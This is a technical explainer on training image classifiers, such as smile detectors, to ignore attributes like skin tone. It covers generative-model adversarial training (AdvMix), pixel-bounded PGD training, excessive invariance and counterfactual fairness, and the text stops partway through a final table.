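# Training classifiers to ignore attribute changes such as skin tone, using generative models

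## Classifiers, attributes and the smile detector that reacts to skin tone

A semantic perturbation changes a meaningful attribute of an input without changing the correct label. For example, darker skin, make-up or different lighting in a photograph of a face does not change whether the person is smiling, but image classifiers often change their output anyway. One family of remedies, developed between 2017 and 2020, uses a generative model (here, a neural network that produces images) to make such changes, searches for the ones that a classifier gets wrong, and trains the classifier on those.

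A smile detector from the AI company DeepMind illustrates the problem. In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) trained a small image classifier in the normal way on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs with forty annotations per face, such as whether the person is smiling or wearing a hat. The detector labelled 90.22% of the test photographs correctly. They then gave it five artificial faces generated by the neural network StyleGAN, and it classified all five as "not smiling". Changing only the fine style of each image, which mostly governs its colours, flipped the output to "smiling" for four of them.

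Gowal and colleagues observed that brighter skin and rosy cheeks tended to shift the detector's prediction towards "smiling". They suggested that the altered pictures look like flash photographs, and that people smile more often in those. One of the pictures seemed to come from an evening event. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it as a qualitative observation based on a few generated faces, and they did not measure skin tone or count the flash photographs in CelebA.

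A larger measurement came four years later, on other detectors. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, edited 30,000 CelebA portraits with a newer version of StyleGAN, making the skin lighter, darker, redder or yellower, and ran the results through the commercial smile detectors of Amazon (AWS) and Microsoft (Azure). For people who were not smiling, the share of correct answers moved like this:

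| Detector | No colour edit | Lighter | Darker | Redder | Yellower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 93.66% | 91.58% | 96.02% | 86.38% | 96.70% |
| Azure | 80.84% | 76.36% | 86.11% | 69.76% | 87.22% |

Making skin lighter or redder produced more false smile detections, and making it darker or yellower produced fewer. Darkening also made AWS miss more real smiles, lowering its accuracy on smiling faces from 92.80% to 88.80%. Changes in redness affected both detectors more than changes in lightness did, so the rosy cheeks in the DeepMind pictures may have mattered more than the brightness, though the two kinds of edit may not have been equally strong. The editing sometimes altered the background or the direction of the gaze, so Thong and colleagues compared each edited face with an unedited copy from the same generator instead of with the original photograph.

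### How training on average error lets this happen

A classifier is a function that maps an input x to one of a fixed set of labels. For a neural network, the function contains a large number of adjustable weights, written w, and the output is a probability for each label. The loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label y: about 0.01 when that probability is 99%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible:

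min over w of E[ loss(x, y) ]

Here E is the average over examples. The formula does not distinguish good reasons for an answer from bad ones. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 60% of the flash-lit faces in a collection are smiling, and 40% of the others. For a face whose mouth is too blurred to show whether it is smiling, the output with the lowest average loss is then a 60% probability of "smiling" under flash and 40% without it. Training will therefore favour a network that uses the flash over one that ignores it.

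This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data but has nothing to do with what makes the label correct. It does no visible harm as long as new photographs come from the same mixture. Accuracy on CelebA's test photographs will not reveal it, since they contain the same pattern as the training photographs. The harm appears when the mixture changes, or when a person does not fit the pattern, such as someone with a straight face and naturally bright, reddish skin.

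An attribute is any describable property of the input, and the label is the property the classifier has to report. The task determines which property is the label. Smiling is the label for a smile detector, but for a system that verifies identity it is only an attribute and should not affect the result.

The smile label has a fairly clear meaning that does not depend on skin tone, but CelebA also has an "Attractive" label that is biased before any training begins. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, examined it on 84,602 pictures of women and found that the darker a woman's skin, the less often the annotators had given her the label. A network that they trained on these labels widened the gap further for the darkest tones. Skin tone is a useful predictor of this label because the annotators' judgement varied with it. Shilova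 and colleagues acknowledge the bias and say that they used the label purely as an illustration. The smile detector is the cleaner example because training a classifier to keep its answer constant across skin tones does not repair biased labels.

### Adversarial training against small pixel changes

The technique that Gowal and colleagues adapted comes from a different problem. Around 2014, researchers found that tiny changes to an image's pixels, too small for a person to notice, could make a network misclassify it with high confidence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard defence its usual form. Instead of the average loss on the examples as they are, training minimises the average loss on the worst nearby version of each:

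min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, δ is a list of changes, one for each pixel value, and ‖δ‖ measures its size, often as the largest single change in the list. The bound ε is the largest size allowed. Gowal and colleagues used 8/255 in one of their comparison runs, so a colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 could shift by at most eight steps. All the images within the bound form the "ball" around x. The inner max finds the image in the ball with the highest loss, E averages that loss over the examples, and the outer min adjusts the weights to make the average as low as possible. If ε is zero, this is ordinary training.

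Nobody can try every δ. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels already has 12,288 values. Projected gradient ascent finds a bad δ, though perhaps not the very worst, in three steps:

1. Start from a random point inside the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction in which the loss rises, and move every value a small fixed amount in that direction.
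3. Wherever the move has carried a value further than ε from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.

The second and third steps repeat for a fixed number of rounds. Training then makes an ordinary weight update, using the altered image together with the original label. (Most papers call the search projected gradient descent, or PGD, since raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

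Training can correct for the worst δ only if the inner search finds it. There is no mathematical guarantee that it will, because the loss surface of a neural network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this experimentally by running the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The peaks it reached had very similar heights, with no outliers. Much higher isolated peaks could still exist, but methods that follow gradients would struggle to find them. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their trained networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects and animals.

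They defined the set of allowed changes in general terms but used the pixel ball in their experiments, and they called richer notions of similarity between images an important direction for later research. The min-max structure works for any set that can be searched. For attributes such as skin tone, however, there was no way to describe the set, because no short formula lists the images that show the same face with a different skin tone.

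### Generators and latent codes

A generator, a network that turns a latent code (a list of numbers) into an image, supplies such a description. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. Training improves both networks until the generator can turn random codes into convincing images.

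The code is far shorter than the image. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) used 128 numbers for colour pictures of churches and towers, which have 12,288 pixel values each, and 64 numbers for handwritten digits. Most random changes to pixels produce noise, but small moves in a good latent space produce another picture of the same sort. When Zhao and colleagues changed the code of a handwritten 5, the generator produced a 5 with a fainter vertical stroke, and a standard digit classifier labelled it a 3. An ordinary pixel attack would have added speckle to the original 5.

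Training a smile detector also requires a disentangled code, in which separate parts control separate attributes, so that skin tone can vary while the mouth stays the same. AdvMix, the method of Gowal and colleagues, keeps fixed the part of the code that may affect the label and runs projected gradient ascent on the rest. The gradient passes back through the classifier and then through the generator, so the search changes the code instead of changing pixels as the older method did.

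Gowal and colleagues concede that a properly disentangled code is rarely available, if only because it is often unclear which variations should affect the label. If changing the fine style also lifts the corners of the mouth a little, part of the change in their smile detector's output is correct, and training it to keep its output constant would teach it to ignore smiles. A large effect of this kind looks unlikely from the published pictures, but pictures alone cannot rule out a small one.

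### From pixel balls to generators, 2017 to 2020

Zhao and colleagues used their generator to probe trained classifiers, and did the same for systems that process text. They sampled codes near the original input's code until the classifier's output changed. The search did not need the classifier's gradients, and they did not use the results for training.

At the end of the same year, *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) introduced training, set up as a min-max problem. The inner search looks for two latent codes whose images are nearly identical in pixels but receive very different outputs. Searching a short code is easier than searching a whole image. In the 2019 revision of the paper, the method raised accuracy on handwritten digits under a pixel-bounded attack to 96.26%, from a previous best of 91.88%. However, the two images still had to be close in pixels,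 which rules out any visible change of skin tone.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the requirement that an adversarial image be a small pixel change to an existing one. They counted as adversarial any image that people label one way and the classifier another, and they searched a generator's codes for such images. A newly generated image, unlike a slightly altered one, cannot be trusted to keep its intended label, so they had five crowd workers vote on each. One of their targets was a digit classifier with a mathematical proof that small pixel changes could cause errors on at most 5.8% of images. The classifier misclassified every image made to attack it, and the voters confirmed the intended digit in 88.8% of them. The proof remained valid because it covered only small pixel changes.

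Song and colleagues generated images from scratch and had no control over particular attributes. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, started from a given photograph and adjusted named attributes, including eyeglasses, age and skin complexion, until a gender classifier trained on CelebA failed. The attack was more effective when it could adjust more attributes. They also reported that attributes cannot be perfectly separated in practice, so for some experiments they chained several single-attribute networks together.

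Later in 2019, AdvMix combined the two lines of work by using a generator to make large, visible changes and applying worst-case training against them. Gowal and colleagues believed theirs was the first work to compare such training with drawing the changes at random, which takes less computation. A few months later, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, generalised the idea beyond faces and any one generator. They replaced the sum x + δ in the formula above with G(x, δ), where G is a network that changes, say, the brightness of x or the amount of snow in it, and δ controls the change. They trained G on unlabelled pictures of those conditions.

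That choice also changed the generator's purpose. In a later account of the approach, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) says that most earlier work used generators to create artificial perturbations that fool a network, whereas a model such as G is meant to capture variation already present in the data.

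## Why a bound on pixel change cannot express the requirement

Any robustness requirement has to specify the inputs to which it applies. For an image x, these inputs form the perturbation set S(x), which contains all the altered versions of x that the classifier must still give x's label. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, describe it informally as the examples that count as equivalent to x. The choice of set determines which changes the classifier learns to ignore.

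For small pixel changes, the set is the ball from the previous section:

S(x) = { x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

For attribute changes, AdvMix builds the set with a generator:

S(x) = { dec(z∥, z̃⊥) : z̃⊥ in Z⊥ }, where x = dec(z∥, z⊥)

Here dec (short for "decoder") is the generator, z∥ is the part of the latent code that may affect the label, and z⊥ is the rest. The set contains every image the generator can produce by keeping z∥ fixed and replacing z⊥ with any value z̃⊥ from the allowed range Z⊥. The definition doesn't limit pixel distance, so two images in the set can have very different pixel values. Wong and Kolter keep a distance limit but apply it to a latent code, so it restricts, for example, how much the lighting may change.

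Gowal and colleagues write T for the set of transformations t that make these replacements, so that t(x) is one altered version of x. Their training objective, the semantic adversarial risk, is

E over (x, y) from D [ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ]

D is the distribution of images x and their labels y, f is the classifier, and L is the loss. The structure is the same as for pixel changes, with t(x) in place of x + δ. The max applies to each image separately, so one face may get darker skin and another make-up.

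If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the share of images for which the classifier gets at least one altered version wrong. That loss has no useful gradient, so training uses cross-entropy instead.

### One face, three changes

Take a 64 by 64 colour photograph of a face, with its 12,288 values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The measure of size used so far, the largest change to any single value, is called the ℓ∞ size. Another common measure, the ℓ2 size, is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so it also depends on how many values change. With invented but plausible figures, three changes compare as follows:

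| Change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | Still the same expression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint speckle: every value moves by 8/255 | 8/255 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Skin tone: half the values move by 0.15 | about 38/255 | 11.8 | Yes |
| Mouth: 600 values move by 0.3 | about 77/255 | 7.3 | No |

(The 600 values are the three colour channels of a patch 20 pixels wide and 10 high.)

An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, a common choice for small photographs, contains the speckle but only about the first fifth of the skin-tone edit, so training on it doesn't require the classifier to ignore the rest of that edit. An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 11.8 to include the whole edit, but a ball that large also contains the edit that removes the smile, which is at an ℓ2 distance of only 7.3. Training on the larger ball would therefore penalise the classifier for changing its output when the person stops smiling.

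The ℓ∞ measure does better in this example, since a ball of radius 38/255 excludes the mouth edit at full strength. But the ball still includes the same edit at half strength, which could be enough to remove a slight smile.

A bound on pixel change allows speckled images that a good face generator would not produce, and it excludes images from the generator whose changes in skin tone far exceed any bound of the usual size. Raising the bound enough to include those skin tones also allows changes of expression, which the generator's set of images is supposed to exclude.

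The same thing happens with real photographs. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) altered a picture of a tennis ball from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in two ways. Adding almost invisible noise produced a change with an ℓ2 size of 24.3, while removing the ball, which left a strawberry as the subject, produced a change of only 23.2. They concede that the example is ambiguous because the picture contains two objects.

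### Why a better distance is hard to find

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that another distance measure would fix this only if it were "aligned", meaning that for every image, all images with the same correct label are closer than any image with a different one. If a distance is not aligned, some images have a same-label version that is further away than the nearest image with a different label. No radius works for a ball around such an image, because a small ball leaves out the same-label version and a ball large enough to include it also includes the image with a different label.

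They also proved that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone with such a distance could classify any new image perfectly by finding the closest labelled example and copying its label.

A generator avoids this difficulty because its set does not have to include every image with the same label as x. The set only has to include the changes of interest and exclude any that alter the label. A very small pixel ball also excludes label changes, but it excludes the skin-tone edit too. Whether the generator's set excludes label changes depends on the assumption that z⊥ has no bearing on the label.

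### Classifiers that ignore too much

Excessive invariance means that a classifier keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found it in networks that had received no adversarial training at all. (They call a change "semantic" when it alters the correct label, which is the opposite of how Gowal and colleagues use the word.)

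They built an ImageNet classifier that can also run backwards. Its last layer preserves all the information in the image, but only 1,000 of the numbers there, one for each class, determine the output. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, yet the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. A gradient search produced similar results on ResNet-152, a standard network that cannot run backwards. They attribute this partly to cross-entropy, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it.

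Those pictures could differ from the originals by any amount. The 2019 and 2020 papers, which share most of their authors, test whether training on a pixel ball makes a classifier ignore changes inside the ball that alter the correct label. Both experiments used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness to large pixel changes.

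The attack in the 2020 paper starts from a test digit, such as an 8, and finds the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changes the test digit towards that one within a fixed limit. The attack uses no classifier. Forty people labelled the results, and Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The label changed for 55 of 100 digits when the attack could alter a few pixels by any amount, and the successful changes altered 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The label changed for 21 of 100 digits when every pixel could change by up to 0.3, and for 37 of 100 when the limit was 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, and 88% of those edits succeeded at the 0.4 limit.

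They then gave the successfully changed digits to several classifiers. The table shows how often three of them agreed with the new human label:

| Change to the digit | No adversarial training | Trained on an ℓ∞ ball of 0.3 | Trained on an ℓ2 ball of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, any amount | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| Every pixel, up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| Every pixel, up to 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% |

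All three networks had 99% accuracy on unaltered digits, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them. The 0% result is the most direct evidence for the argument, because those changes lie inside the ball on which the network was trained. But it rests on few digits, because the automated attack changed the human label only 21 times in 100 at that limit. In a further series of networks, those trained on larger balls were steadily worse at recognising changed digits. Even a network trained with a limit below 0.1 did worse than one with no adversarial training.

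A mathematical proof of robustness did not help either. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier proven to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST's test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On their 100 automatically generated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct, but it assumes that every image within the 0.4 limit keeps its original label.

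Such a classifier can still do well on ordinary test digits because MNIST contains few of the in-between shapes that would expose the fault, and because it has shortcuts that still work after large pixel changes. One is the number of bright pixels, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well in this dataset even though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

### How far the evidence reaches

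The size of the harm depends on the comparison. In the 2019 paper, the network without adversarial training agreed with people on 54% of the digits with a few changed pixels, and one of the defended networks agreed on 58%. On the digits where every pixel could move by up to 0.3, the undefended network scored 0%, as did most of the defended ones. The 2020 paper compares the defended networks with a stronger undefended one, a ResNet-18, and the gap is much clearer.

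A change of 0.3 is also about ten times the 8/255 that researchers commonly allow for small colour photographs. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues relied mostly on examples from other work. In one example, a structured pattern of size 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. In others, changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10's small photographs, and 32/255 was enough to move an image gradually from one class to another. All of these changes are smaller than the 38/255 of the skin-tone edit above. The examples are a reason to be wary of balls large enough to include such an edit, but they do not show that training at 8/255 makes a smile detector ignore smiles.

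Later work has tried to reduce the trade-off. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained an MNIST classifier on both kinds of altered digit: those that keep their label and those that people read as a different digit. They tested it on 100 digits of the first kind and on Tramèr and colleagues' 100 hand-edited digits:

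| Training | Unaltered digits | Pixel attack | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Pixel ball only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds together recovered more than half of the accuracy lost on relabelled digits, but did not reach the 80.0% of ordinary training. It also lowered accuracy under the pixel attack by about ten points. Training on the two kinds one after the other worked less well. The new labels also had to come from people, because the automated attack often fails to change the digit. When Rauter and colleagues used the labels the algorithm assigned, accuracy fell sharply.

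Asking people to label images during training is impractical for larger tasks. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) describes a method that avoids this. It alternates between changes that should keep the label and changes that may alter it, using attacks chosen to produce each kind and a different loss for each. For changes that may alter the label, it uses the model's own prediction in place of human judgement. This is a substantial assumption, since the concern is that the model and people disagree about these images.

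Tramèr and colleagues tested another partial remedy, closer to attribute training, in which they rotated and shifted the digits slightly before adding the worst pixel change. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, but those trained with large pixel limits still did worse than an undefended network. Their explanation is that enforcing a true invariance, such as indifference to a slight rotation, rules out some of the shortcuts that support false invariances. Skin-tone edits could do the same for a smile detector if they do not change the smile.

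### What generators do in current pixel training

Generative models have also become important in pixel-ball training, where they supply extra training images but don't define the perturbation set. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps, to generate extra training images, between one million and 50 million for CIFAR-10. The training procedure then searches a pixel ball around each of these images for the worst pixel change. The ball has an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

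The results are far better than in 2017, when Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Huang and colleagues report 55.27% for a standard network trained without generated images and 67.31% for a similar one trained with 20 million. Their best network, trained with 50 million, reaches 72.03% under attack and 95.13% on unaltered images. The networks and the length of training also differ, so the extra images do not account for the whole improvement. A small part of the best result comes from also training the classifier to make its internal representation of an image more like the diffusion model's. On ImageNet, their best accuracy under attack is 56.42%.

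In the formula for semantic adversarial risk, a diffusion model that supplies training images affects the average E, because it provides more examples of x. AdvMix's generator affects the max, because it determines which altered versions of each x the search can include. Training on fifty million extra faces would not by itself require a classifier to give the same answer for two skin tones of the same face.

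Training against bounded pixel changes can still help somewhat with colour. Gowal and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on artificially coloured digits when the colours in the training data were misleading, and they suggested that the bound allows slight changes of colour. How well classifiers trained this way handle larger attribute changes has to be measured.

### Why train on the worst case when nobody is attacking

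Worst-case training comes from computer security, where an attacker chooses the input. Differences in skin tone don't come from someone trying to defeat a smile detector, so the method needs a different justification here.

Training on worst-case variants helps mainly because it covers rare combinations of attributes. Average loss weights each kind of image by its frequency, so if one image in a thousand combines a straight face with bright, reddish skin, a network can get all of them wrong and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Random augmentation, which trains on variants drawn at random, helps only if the draws include the rare cases. If a generator produces an attribute in 0.1% of its images, five random variants of a photograph will include it about 0.5% of the time. A worst-case search can find that attribute directly if the classifier currently handles it badly.

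Gowal and colleagues tested this with digits coloured red, green or blue and a very simple (linear) classifier. They made two of the colours rare by training the generator mostly on red digits, then compared random and worst-case training:

| Generator's training data | Random variants | Worst-case variants |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced colours | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

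On unaltered test digits, accuracy with worst-case training barely changed as green and blue became rarer, while accuracy with random training fell sharply. But when the colours were balanced, random training was better by more than three points, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to the instability of adversarial training. The advantage of worst-case training therefore depends on some colours being rare. Someone who knew which variants were rare could instead draw them more often, which would take less computation than running a search.

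The choice of goal also matters for what the resulting number means. Imagine four photographs, each in a light-skinned and a dark-skinned version. A detector gets the dark versions of A and B wrong, gets the light version of C wrong, and gets both versions of D right. There are then three reasonable ways to state its error:

- Over all eight pictures, the error is 37.5%. Random augmentation aims to reduce this average.
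- On dark skin the error is 50%, and on light skin it is 25%. A distributional goal aims to reduce the higher of the two.
- Three of the four photographs have at least one version that the detector gets wrong, which makes 75%. This is the semantic adversarial risk.

The distributional figure is the closest to what people experience, because a real person does not appear in two skin tones. The 75% figure measures how often skin tone alone can make the detector wrong, and no group of users would see that error rate. It is the right measure if the aim is to remove the detector's dependence on skin tone. It is also the strictest of the three, and lowering it may reduce accuracy elsewhere.

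Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that worst-case training is often too conservative for this reason. They propose requiring the classifier to be right on most members of the perturbation set instead of all of them. In their theoretical analysis, this avoids trade-offs that worst-case training makes in accuracy and in the number of training examples it needs. Their algorithm also takes considerably less computation. They tested it on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, so the results do not show how well it would work for skin tone. If the tolerated failures were mainly on images of people with very dark skin, this approach would lose the coverage of rare cases that justified worst-case training.

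Wong and Kolter point out that a perturbation set meant for random sampling should give realistic changes a high probability, whereas one meant for worst-case search should at least contain close approximations of them. Worst-case search is also more sensitive to the generator's mistakes. If one variant in a thousand turns a smile into a straight face, random augmentation will rarely use it. But a classifier that correctly recognizes the straight face will have a high loss on that variant, so worst-case search will tend to select it for training.

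## Deciding which attributes the label may depend on

AdvMix changes one part of the latent code and assumes that this part has no bearing on the label. Gowal and colleagues write the premise as

P(y | z∥, z⊥) = P(y | z∥)

The left side is the probability of label y given the whole code, and the right side is the probability given only z∥. If the two are equal, z⊥ adds no information about y beyond what z∥ provides, so an ideal classifier can ignore z⊥ without losing accuracy.

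The premise can hold even when skin tone and smiling are correlated. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 light-skinned and 1,000 dark-skinned faces, and 600 of the light-skinned people and 400 of the dark-skinned people are smiling. Given only skin tone, the probability of a smile is 60% for a light-skinned person and 40% for a dark-skinned person. But if every mouth is clearly visible and z∥ encodes its shape, the premise holds because z∥ determines the label. The probability of a smile is then 100% for a smiling mouth and 0% for a straight one, whatever the skin tone.

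If the mouths are too blurred to read, as in the earlier flash example, z∥ no longer determines the label and the premise is false, even though skin tone does not cause anyone to smile.

### When the annotators' labels depend on skin tone

The premise can also fail because of the people who label the pictures. Suppose 1,000 light-skinned and 1,000 dark-skinned faces have the same ambiguous half-smile, and annotators mark 60% of the light-skinned faces as smiling but only 40% of the dark-skinned ones. Two classifiers could then score as follows:

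| Classifier | Light-skinned faces matching the label | Dark-skinned faces matching the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "smiling" for light skin, "not smiling" for dark | 600 | 600 | 60% |
| Answers "smiling" for every face | 600 | 400 | 50% |

On the ambiguous faces, the classifier that ignores skin tone scores 50%, the same as answering "not smiling" for every face or tossing a coin. It does what its developers wanted, but it scores ten points lower than the classifier that reproduces the annotators' bias. If ambiguous faces made up a tenth of a test set and both classifiers were right about all the others, the biased classifier would score 96% and the other 95%. A developer who chose between them on accuracy would pick the biased one.

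The blurred faces give the same 60% and 40%, but their labels are correct, and the classifier that ignores skin tone really makes more mistakes. Nothing in the table distinguishes the two situations, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the labels, such as what the people photographed say they were doing.

But in a new collection of blurred faces where 40% of the light-skinned people and 60% of the dark-skinned people are smiling, the accuracy of the classifier that uses tone drops to 40%, while that of the classifier that ignores it stays at 50%. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) proved a general result about such shifts for cases where the label is a cause of the input, as a smile is a cause of what the photograph shows. If only the non-causal association between label and attribute changes, and the overall frequency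 of each label stays the same, the best invariant classifier on the old data is also the best invariant classifier on the new data.

Training on edited copies reduces the effect of the annotators' bias, but it does not recover the correct labels. Suppose training adds a copy of each ambiguous face in the other skin tone and keeps the original label. The light-skinned pictures now consist of 1,000 originals, 600 of them marked as smiling, and 1,000 edited copies, 400 of them marked as smiling. That is 50% overall, and the same holds for the dark-skinned pictures, so the network learns the average of the annotators' two standards. When one group is larger, the average is closer to the standard applied to that group. If 80% of the original faces had been light-skinned, the average would be 56% at both tones, and the most probable label for every ambiguous face would be "smiling".

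Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, measured a penalty of this kind on real data. They predicted first-year grades using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The root mean square error was 0.873 with all the information and 0.894 with race and sex left out. It rose to 0.918 and 0.929 for two predictors designed to be unaffected by race and sex. But Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex had biased the grades as well as the entrance scores, so these errors do not show how much worse the fair predictors would be at identifying able students.

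### When the evidence looks different on different skin

Skin tone barely affects the shape of a smile, but it changes how many signs of skin disease look. Inflammation that appears pink or red on light skin can appear violet, brown or grey on dark skin, and it can be hard to see. A dermatology classifier should still give two patients with the same disease the same diagnosis, so it has to interpret the colour of a rash relative to the surrounding skin.

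A toy calculation shows how the wrong edit would damage such a classifier. Suppose that visible redness equals the severity of a rash minus the darkness of the skin, all in arbitrary units, and that a severity of 4 or more needs treatment:

| Picture | Severity | Darkness | Visible redness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned patient | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Dark-skinned patient | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Light-skinned patient, skin darkened by an edit that leaves the rash alone | 5, according to the label | 3 | 5 |

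A good classifier adds the darkness back to the redness and gets a severity of 5 for both real patients. For the edited picture it gets 8, which is also reasonable, because a rash that looks that red on dark skin would be severe. Training it to answer 5 for the edited picture teaches it to use only redness. It would then give the real dark-skinned patient a severity of 2 and recommend no treatment. If the edit also reduced the visible redness to 2, training the classifier to answer 5 would teach it to account for darkness.

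Research on discrimination calls these two kinds of change *ceteris paribus* and *mutatis mutandis*. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) examines how to choose the "comparator", the person with whom someone claiming discrimination should be compared. A *ceteris paribus* comparator differs only in the protected attribute, such as race or sex. A *mutatis mutandis* comparator also differs in whatever the attribute has affected. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) points out that the *mutatis mutandis* change needs additional knowledge, such as a causal model that links the attribute to the others. For a rash, that means knowing how the disease looks on each skin tone, which a generator could learn only from pictures of the disease on those skin tones.

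The toy example also shows that a classifier may need to use skin tone to give the same answer at every skin tone. Kusner and colleagues make the same point with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge members of that race. A linear model that receives both race and car colour can subtract the effect of race on colour, which makes its prices fair by Kusner and colleagues' definition.

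Whether to train a classifier to ignore an edit therefore depends on the task as well as the attribute. An edit that only darkens the skin is reasonable for training a smile detector, but harmful for training a classifier that detects inflammation. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave the analyst to judge whether a dependence is spurious in each application.

### Individual fairness, counterfactual fairness and counterfactual invariance

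Three definitions from the literature on fairness and causation resemble the requirement that AdvMix imposes.

Individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here M(x) is the list of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the possible outcomes for person x, D measures how far apart two such lists are, and d measures how different two people are for the task. Suppose D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two lists give to any set of outcomes. If d is 0.1 for two loan applicants, their chances of getting the loan may then differ by at most ten percentage points. The definition rules out little until someone specifies d. Dwork and colleagues call specifying d one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggest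 that a regulator or civil rights organisation might propose it and that it should be open to public debate.

Counterfactual fairness, the definition of Kusner and colleagues, compares a person with the same person in a world where a protected attribute A had been different:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the prediction, X is everything else observed about the person, and A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′. The calculation, which requires a causal model, infers the person's unobserved background characteristics from x and a, sets A to a′, and recomputes everything that A affects, including the prediction. This is a *mutatis mutandis* comparison, because X may change along with A. The model rests partly on conjecture. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that many models fit the same data, and that even experiments cannot in general determine which is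 right.

Veitch and colleagues define counterfactual invariance for any attribute Z that should not influence a prediction:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

X(z) is the input that would have existed if Z had been z. The equation may fail in cases that have zero probability. When Z is a protected attribute, they treat this as equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

If a classifier gives the same output for every picture in a generated perturbation set, it satisfies individual fairness for pairs of pictures in that set, even with d set to zero. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, use this version of the definition and certify that it holds for some images. This version does not constrain how the classifier treats two people who are equally suited to a loan.

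The same classifier is counterfactually invariant to skin tone only if the generated picture matches X(z′), the photograph the camera would have taken of the same person with a different skin tone. The picture with the edited rash does not match X(z′). Counterfactual fairness with respect to race is even harder to achieve, because race can also affect a photograph through clothing, hairstyle or location, and a skin-tone edit changes none of those.

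### Unequal results from a detector that ignores skin tone

Invariance to an edit doesn't guarantee equal outcomes for groups of real people. Suppose a smile detector looks only at the mouth and recognises a smile only when the teeth show. Changing the skin tone never changes its answer. In an invented test set, light-skinned people smile more often, and their smiles show teeth more often:

| | Light-skinned | Dark-skinned |
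|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Smiling | 600 | 400 |
| Smiling with teeth showing | 540 | 240 |
| Share that the detector labels "smiling" | 54% | 24% |
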